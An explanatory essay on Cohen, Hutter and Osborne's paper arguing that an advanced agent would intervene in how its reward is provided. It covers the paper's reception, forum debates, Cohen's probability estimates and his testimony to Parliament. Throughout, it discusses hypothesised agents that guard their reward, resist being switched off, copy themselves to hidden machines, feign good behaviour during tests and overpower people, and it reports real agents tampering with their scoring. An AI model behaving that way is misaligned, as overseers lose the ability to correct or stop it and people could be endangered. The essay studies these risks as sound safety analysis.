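A version of the question that DeepMind declined to answer in 2022 came up again in August 2026, when Lila Ibrahim, a senior DeepMind executive, told Fortune (2026) that the odds of AI causing human extinction are not zero. She was reluctant to give a percentage. "There's a lot of things that could go wrong," she said. She also warned that if people do nothing to reduce the risk, "we're ending up exactly where we don't want to go".

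A newspaper could now accurately report that DeepMind warns of human extinction, though the 2022 paper did not justify that claim. But DeepMind has said publicly only that catastrophe is possible, while Cohen tweeted that it was "not just possible, but likely" under the paper's conditions.

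## How Cohen explained the paper afterwards, and how it was received

After the news coverage, Cohen explained his argument at much greater length in an article, a podcast interview and a prize essay. He didn't mention the coverage in the article or on the podcast, but in all three he clarified a point that it had left obscure.

### Cohen's longer explanations

Most of the news stories had left out the paper's assumptions. In October 2022, Cohen and Hutter wrote a short article for the public in The Conversation that labelled five of the six as assumptions. They didn't label the one about forming hypotheses, writing only that the agent "should realise" that both explanations fit its past rewards. They admitted that this "may start to feel like a lot of assumptions" and asked readers to notice how plausible each one is.

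They also rejected the natural misreading that the danger comes from "evil or foolish" operators who hand out the wrong rewards. They acknowledged the limits of existing technology, writing that a specialist asked to train a robot to tend a botanical garden may laugh. But they were as blunt about extinction as the headlines had been.

Besides raising a possible ban on long-term planners, Cohen and Hutter asked other scholars to weigh in and technical researchers to design advanced agents that violate the paper's assumptions. They also argued that no military should expect to make a usable weapon out of an agent that meets those assumptions, because a weapon has to be directable as well as destructive. Few groups were trying to build such an agent, and Cohen and Hutter thought those few might be open to persuasion.

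On Hear This Idea, one of the hosts introduced the paper as "one specific story" about how AI could go wrong, and not the main thing that safety researchers worry about. The host also asked whether somewhat weaker agents might cause a smaller version of the same disaster. Cohen doubted it, because people would switch off such an agent as soon as it did anything that looked bad. By this reasoning, a far-sighted agent should behave well until it is strong enough to win.

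Cohen wrote the essay for the Future Fund, a grant-maker offering prizes for work on the probability of an AI catastrophe. He assumed that somebody would deploy human-level AI by 2070, listed the ways humanity might survive afterwards, and gave each a probability he considered too optimistic.

| How humanity survives | Cohen's optimistic figure |
|---|---|
| Governments outlaw dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
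| One group, or a few, stops everyone else with ordinary weapons, spyware or weaker AI | 15% |
| One group, or a few, stops everyone else with a very advanced AI that avoids the paper's argument | 13% |
| Fewer than ten careless groups ever run such an agent, even without a ban | 3% |
| Careless groups run such agents, but at least one assumption fails every time | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

That leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Adding up the figures overstates the chance of survival because it ignores overlap between the routes to survival, so Cohen's real estimate was higher than 39%, though he didn't say by how much. The method's weakness is that it counts any route missing from the list as extinction. One commenter noted that most estimates of this kind multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong, whereas Cohen makes catastrophe the default and asks what could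 prevent it.

The essay is still much clearer than the press coverage about what Cohen believed. He estimated the probability that the assumptions would fail separately from making the argument that depends on them. He also wrote that merely human-level AI poses no existential risk, except by helping people build something more advanced, and he did not say when the catastrophe would happen.

### General readers

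The Slashdot post drew 146 comments, most of them reactions to Motherboard's summary. One commenter argued that the instinct for self-preservation comes from Darwinian evolution, which machines don't go through. The commenter gave the example of a cruise missile, whose control program engineers copy if the missile successfully destroys itself, so nothing would lead the program to avoid destruction. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will have animal instincts, but Cohen's agent protects itself only because it would collect no reward if people switched it off. That reasoning is hard to find in the extracts on Slashdot.

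Another commenter pointed out that the Sun produces far more energy than anything on Earth, so a clever machine would simply leave. A third suggested giving the AI the equivalent of drugs, with unlimited reward for doing nothing. Cohen expects the agent to arrange something close to this for itself, and he worries about what it would do to make sure nobody ever cut off the reward.

One commenter who had skimmed the paper counted "ONE equation" and "THREE lines of pseudocode", found no links to code, simulations or derivations, and asked whether such papers were typical of the field. Another commenter, with a graduate degree in AI, said they weren't, but that sciences occasionally need a debate about moral questions. The first commenter was unconvinced, and answered that nobody needs to be a philosophical genius to see that an unrestrained, godlike AI could wipe out humanity.

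The reader had a point about the paper's thin mathematics, but that summary leaves out the contribution Cohen and his co-authors intended, an explanation of why an agent would turn on people even when its designers had measured exactly the right thing.

The coverage clearly prompted this discussion, as well as a dismissive article in Mind Matters. Its writer compares AI apocalypses to explanations of why ET hasn't landed, describing the latter as a fascinating topic that lacks only "a live subject". The writer recommends worrying instead about Amazon getting floor plans of people's homes from robot vacuum cleaners, and about shops making customers do the cashier's work. The article links to the paper but doesn't discuss its reasoning.

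### Alignment researchers and peer review

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argued with Cohen on the forum where he posted his essay. They were responding to the essay and the paper, and there is no sign in the discussion that the news stories prompted it.

Cohen had started the quarrel. He told the prize judges that his was the only peer-reviewed argument that an AI catastrophe is likely, and that computer scientists had "certified" it "as valid". He said his critics' blog posts shouldn't count as part of the literature. In an appendix, he claimed to have refuted the main safety proposals of OpenAI and DeepMind, Hutter's employer, except those based on short-sighted agents or on staying close to human behaviour.

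Several commenters objected to the word "certified". One said that peer review establishes roughly that an author isn't an obvious crank and that the argument would interest specialists. The commenter added that reviewers make mistakes, journals hardly ever retract papers, and rejected authors can try another journal. The commenter had also reviewed papers without spending much time checking the proofs. Cohen replied that reviewers do aim to check validity, even if they sometimes fail, and offered to bet on a survey of academic computer scientists. The commenter declined, saying that academics would naturally speak well of their own system.

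Cohen was probably right about what reviewers intend, though his critics were probably right about how much reviewers achieve. The dispute matters less than it seems, because even a perfect review for validity would support only the claim that the paper's conclusion holds if its assumptions do. The prize judges also needed to know how likely those assumptions were.

Some of the response was hostile, but one commenter thought the paper's peer review was valuable outside the forum and expected to cite the paper to people who wouldn't otherwise listen.

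### Does a trained agent want reward?

A more serious objection takes its name from a post by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, "Reward is not the optimization target". The Hear This Idea host explained it with dogs. Instead of training one dog with treats, a breeder could take a litter of ten, pick the one that does the task best, and breed from it. After many generations the dogs would be excellent at the task without knowing anything about a reward. Reinforcement learning may work more like breeding. Reward shapes the agent during training, but it doesn't follow that the trained agent wants reward.

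A commenter on Cohen's essay made the same point with the example of a monk. The monk can work out that narcotics would feel more intensely rewarding than any meditation, and that taking them would change what he wants. He still doesn't take them, because he judges the plan by his current goals. He satisfies the paper's first assumption by forming good hypotheses about where reward comes from, but he doesn't act to get more of it.

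Cohen based his reply on the agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. He argued that because the agent has to find out what raises its score and then do that, it is deliberately maximising reward, whatever its deeper motive. He compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably end up in jail if he tried to walk into the White House, which doesn't require knowing why he wanted to go in.

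He also conceded that he had worded the first assumption badly, and regretted not making clear that he meant the agent's hypotheses to include a deliberate model of where its reward comes from. His critic wasn't satisfied, because the monk models the source of his reward too. Another commenter added that somebody who loves video games doesn't want a high score that comes from cheating.

This last remark is about the main disagreement. One player might treat the score as a clue to what the game's designer wants, and another might treat it as the thing to maximise. The two behave alike until they have a chance to cheat. In the paper's terms, the first player has settled on the distal hypothesis. Cohen agreed on the podcast that saying a chess program believes reward comes from winning means the same as saying it just wants to win. He thinks an agent would need an enormous built-in bias to settle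 on that view without testing it, while his critics think ordinary training might produce such goals. The dispute is therefore mostly about the third assumption, on bias, and rewording the first assumption doesn't settle it.

The podcast hosts raised evolution as a possible counterexample. Natural selection "rewards" people for leaving descendants, yet few people organise their lives around having as many as possible. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world, he said, can simulate situations that have never happened and correct the agent before they do. This is a reasonable forecast about better algorithms, but it implies that a weaker training process can produce an agent with goals other than reward.

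Even if the objection is right and an agent doesn't want reward, it might still intervene in how reward is provided. A commenter quoted Quintin Pope, one of Turner's allies, who expected that an AI would probably want control of its reward button to stop people from using it to change the AI's values.

Cohen also conceded, unprompted, that his argument needs the agent to be *able* to test its hypotheses, which the paper does not list as a separate assumption. He excused the omission "on a technicality", since an impossible experiment can count as infinitely expensive and the fourth assumption says that experiments are cheap. An agent that no longer sees its rewards cannot run such a test. If it still took both hypotheses seriously, it would try to satisfy both by guarding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera and also making the world good enough to raise the number on the box. Cohen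 thought such designs had some chance of being safe.

### Before Parliament

On 25 January 2023 Cohen and Osborne were the first witnesses in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*, the committee had opened the inquiry in October 2022 to scrutinise the government's proposals for regulation. In the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), MPs refer three times to written evidence from the pair and never to the September headlines or DeepMind. There is no evidence that the headlines helped anyone on the committee to think of them, though they may have.

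Tracey Crouch MP asked about risks to people who use AI or encounter it in everyday life. Cohen replied that superhuman AI carries a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone", and this line made the news. He then described a dog that finds the treat cupboard. In the transcript, this comparison is Cohen's, while the one about a dog in the Seine is Osborne's. Because a dog that gets into a cupboard is only a nuisance, Cohen added the example of someone who goes into the woods to train a bear by giving and withholding treats. The bear will probably take the bag of treats by force.

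Crouch said Cohen had implied that nothing could be done. Cohen answered, "No, it can." He said the danger came from one class of algorithms, which lawmakers could ban while leaving "an enormous set of economically valuable forms of AI". He thought "AI" was the wrong concept to base a law on, and proposed rules for agents that use a learned model of the world to plan over the long term.

Stephen Metcalfe, an MP, asked why people couldn't just pull the plug, a question a Slashdot commenter had also raised. Cohen said they could today, but a much cleverer system would raise no alarm until it had copied itself to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic. Aaron Bell, another MP, compared it to the old fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might destroy the universe. Cohen replied that physicists had looked closer at that fear and found nothing in it, whereas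 academics who look closer at advanced agents remain worried.

Much of the session was about the limits of existing systems. Osborne said that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence", and that ChatGPT couldn't work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster. Osborne also talked about biased hiring software, police use of facial recognition and an arms race between technology companies. Cohen couldn't name a case of AI replacing workers outright. He thought there was a small chance that superhuman AI would arrive within five years, but that it might take another sixty.

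### The "kill everyone" headlines

These headlines were better than September's, because most of them kept the word "could". TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023) is a fair summary of what Cohen said in that answer, but some of the coverage got details wrong. The Independent's *'Superhuman AI' could cause human extinction, MPs told* inserts Cohen's remark about machines outfoxing people into a quotation from Osborne. It also reports Osborne as saying, without qualification, that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In the transcript, Osborne says that if everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, countries might be able to govern it in a similar way. Four months earlier, the same newspaper had attributed a Motherboard reporter's sentence to the authors.

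Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* makes the opposite mistake and credits Cohen with the comparison to nuclear regulation. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* repeats The Telegraph's statement that AI could take control of "its own programming", but Cohen had told MPs that an agent might seize control of its feedback. The closest match to The Week's headline in the transcript is Osborne's conditional remark about technology that "perhaps eliminates all human life".

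Computer Weekly covered the same session without mentioning extinction. Its story is about the arms race and jobs, which took up at least as much of the hearing. The Independent's piece did not mention that Cohen thought the risk was avoidable, or that he and Osborne had a low opinion of the AI of the day.

The argument did come up in Parliament on 22 February, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned executives from Google, BT and Microsoft. Katherine Fletcher, who had heard Cohen in January, asked them about "long-term planning algorithms that are going to be smarter than us". Microsoft's Hugh Milward replied that he didn't know what such an algorithm was. In *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is*, a column for the magazine Spiked, Orlowski mocked the question as a "wild fiction" and cited Osborne and Cohen on how limited AI was. Fletcher's phrase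 is so close to Cohen's that she probably got it from his testimony rather than from the press.

That August the committee, by then renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published an interim report. Its press notice, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, includes an "existential challenge" among the twelve. Many other people had already been warning about extinction, so Cohen and Osborne can't take much credit for its inclusion.

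### How the argument reads in 2026

Cohen later described the paper more narrowly than he had on Twitter. In a podcast from around the time of California's 2024 debate over the AI safety bill SB 1047, he told the Center for AI Policy that the paper was "not really making any statement about which agents we are likely to make". This stated the paper's conditional claim more plainly than he had in 2022. He still expected an agent that met the paper's assumptions to escape human control and probably cause extinction as a side effect.

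Cohen called the chatbots of the time an "unholy hybrid". They count as reinforcement learners because developers train them on human ratings, but he thought their strength came from imitating human text, which he considers much safer. This is less reassuring the more developers rely on reinforcement learning to make agents capable.

By 2026 researchers had caught AI agents tampering with their own scoring, or going out of their way to learn how it worked. These findings are relevant to the first half of the argument, about whether agents will intervene in the provision of reward, and make it much harder to dismiss the idea as a thought experiment about a magic box. They also somewhat weaken the objection that trained agents need not care about reward, although Turner's side could answer that training had only strengthened cheating habits that happened to earn reward.

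On the podcast, Cohen expected a far-sighted agent to avoid suspicious behaviour until nobody could switch it off. Agents that cheat and get caught fit this reasoning only loosely, because they aren't being that patient. They are probably pursuing the score on their current task, which is closer to what a short-sighted agent would do if cheating were easy.

The second half of the argument, about takeover and extinction, depends on whether an agent could seize the infrastructure it needs and beat the people trying to stop it. Changing a test score doesn't show that an agent could do either. Cohen doubts that anyone can safely find out by experiment, because giving a powerful agent a real opportunity to escape would be reckless, and a fake one works only if the agent is fooled. He told the Center for AI Policy that an agent that recognised the test would behave well to be let out, and that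 years of good results with weaker agents would then be "of no relevance".
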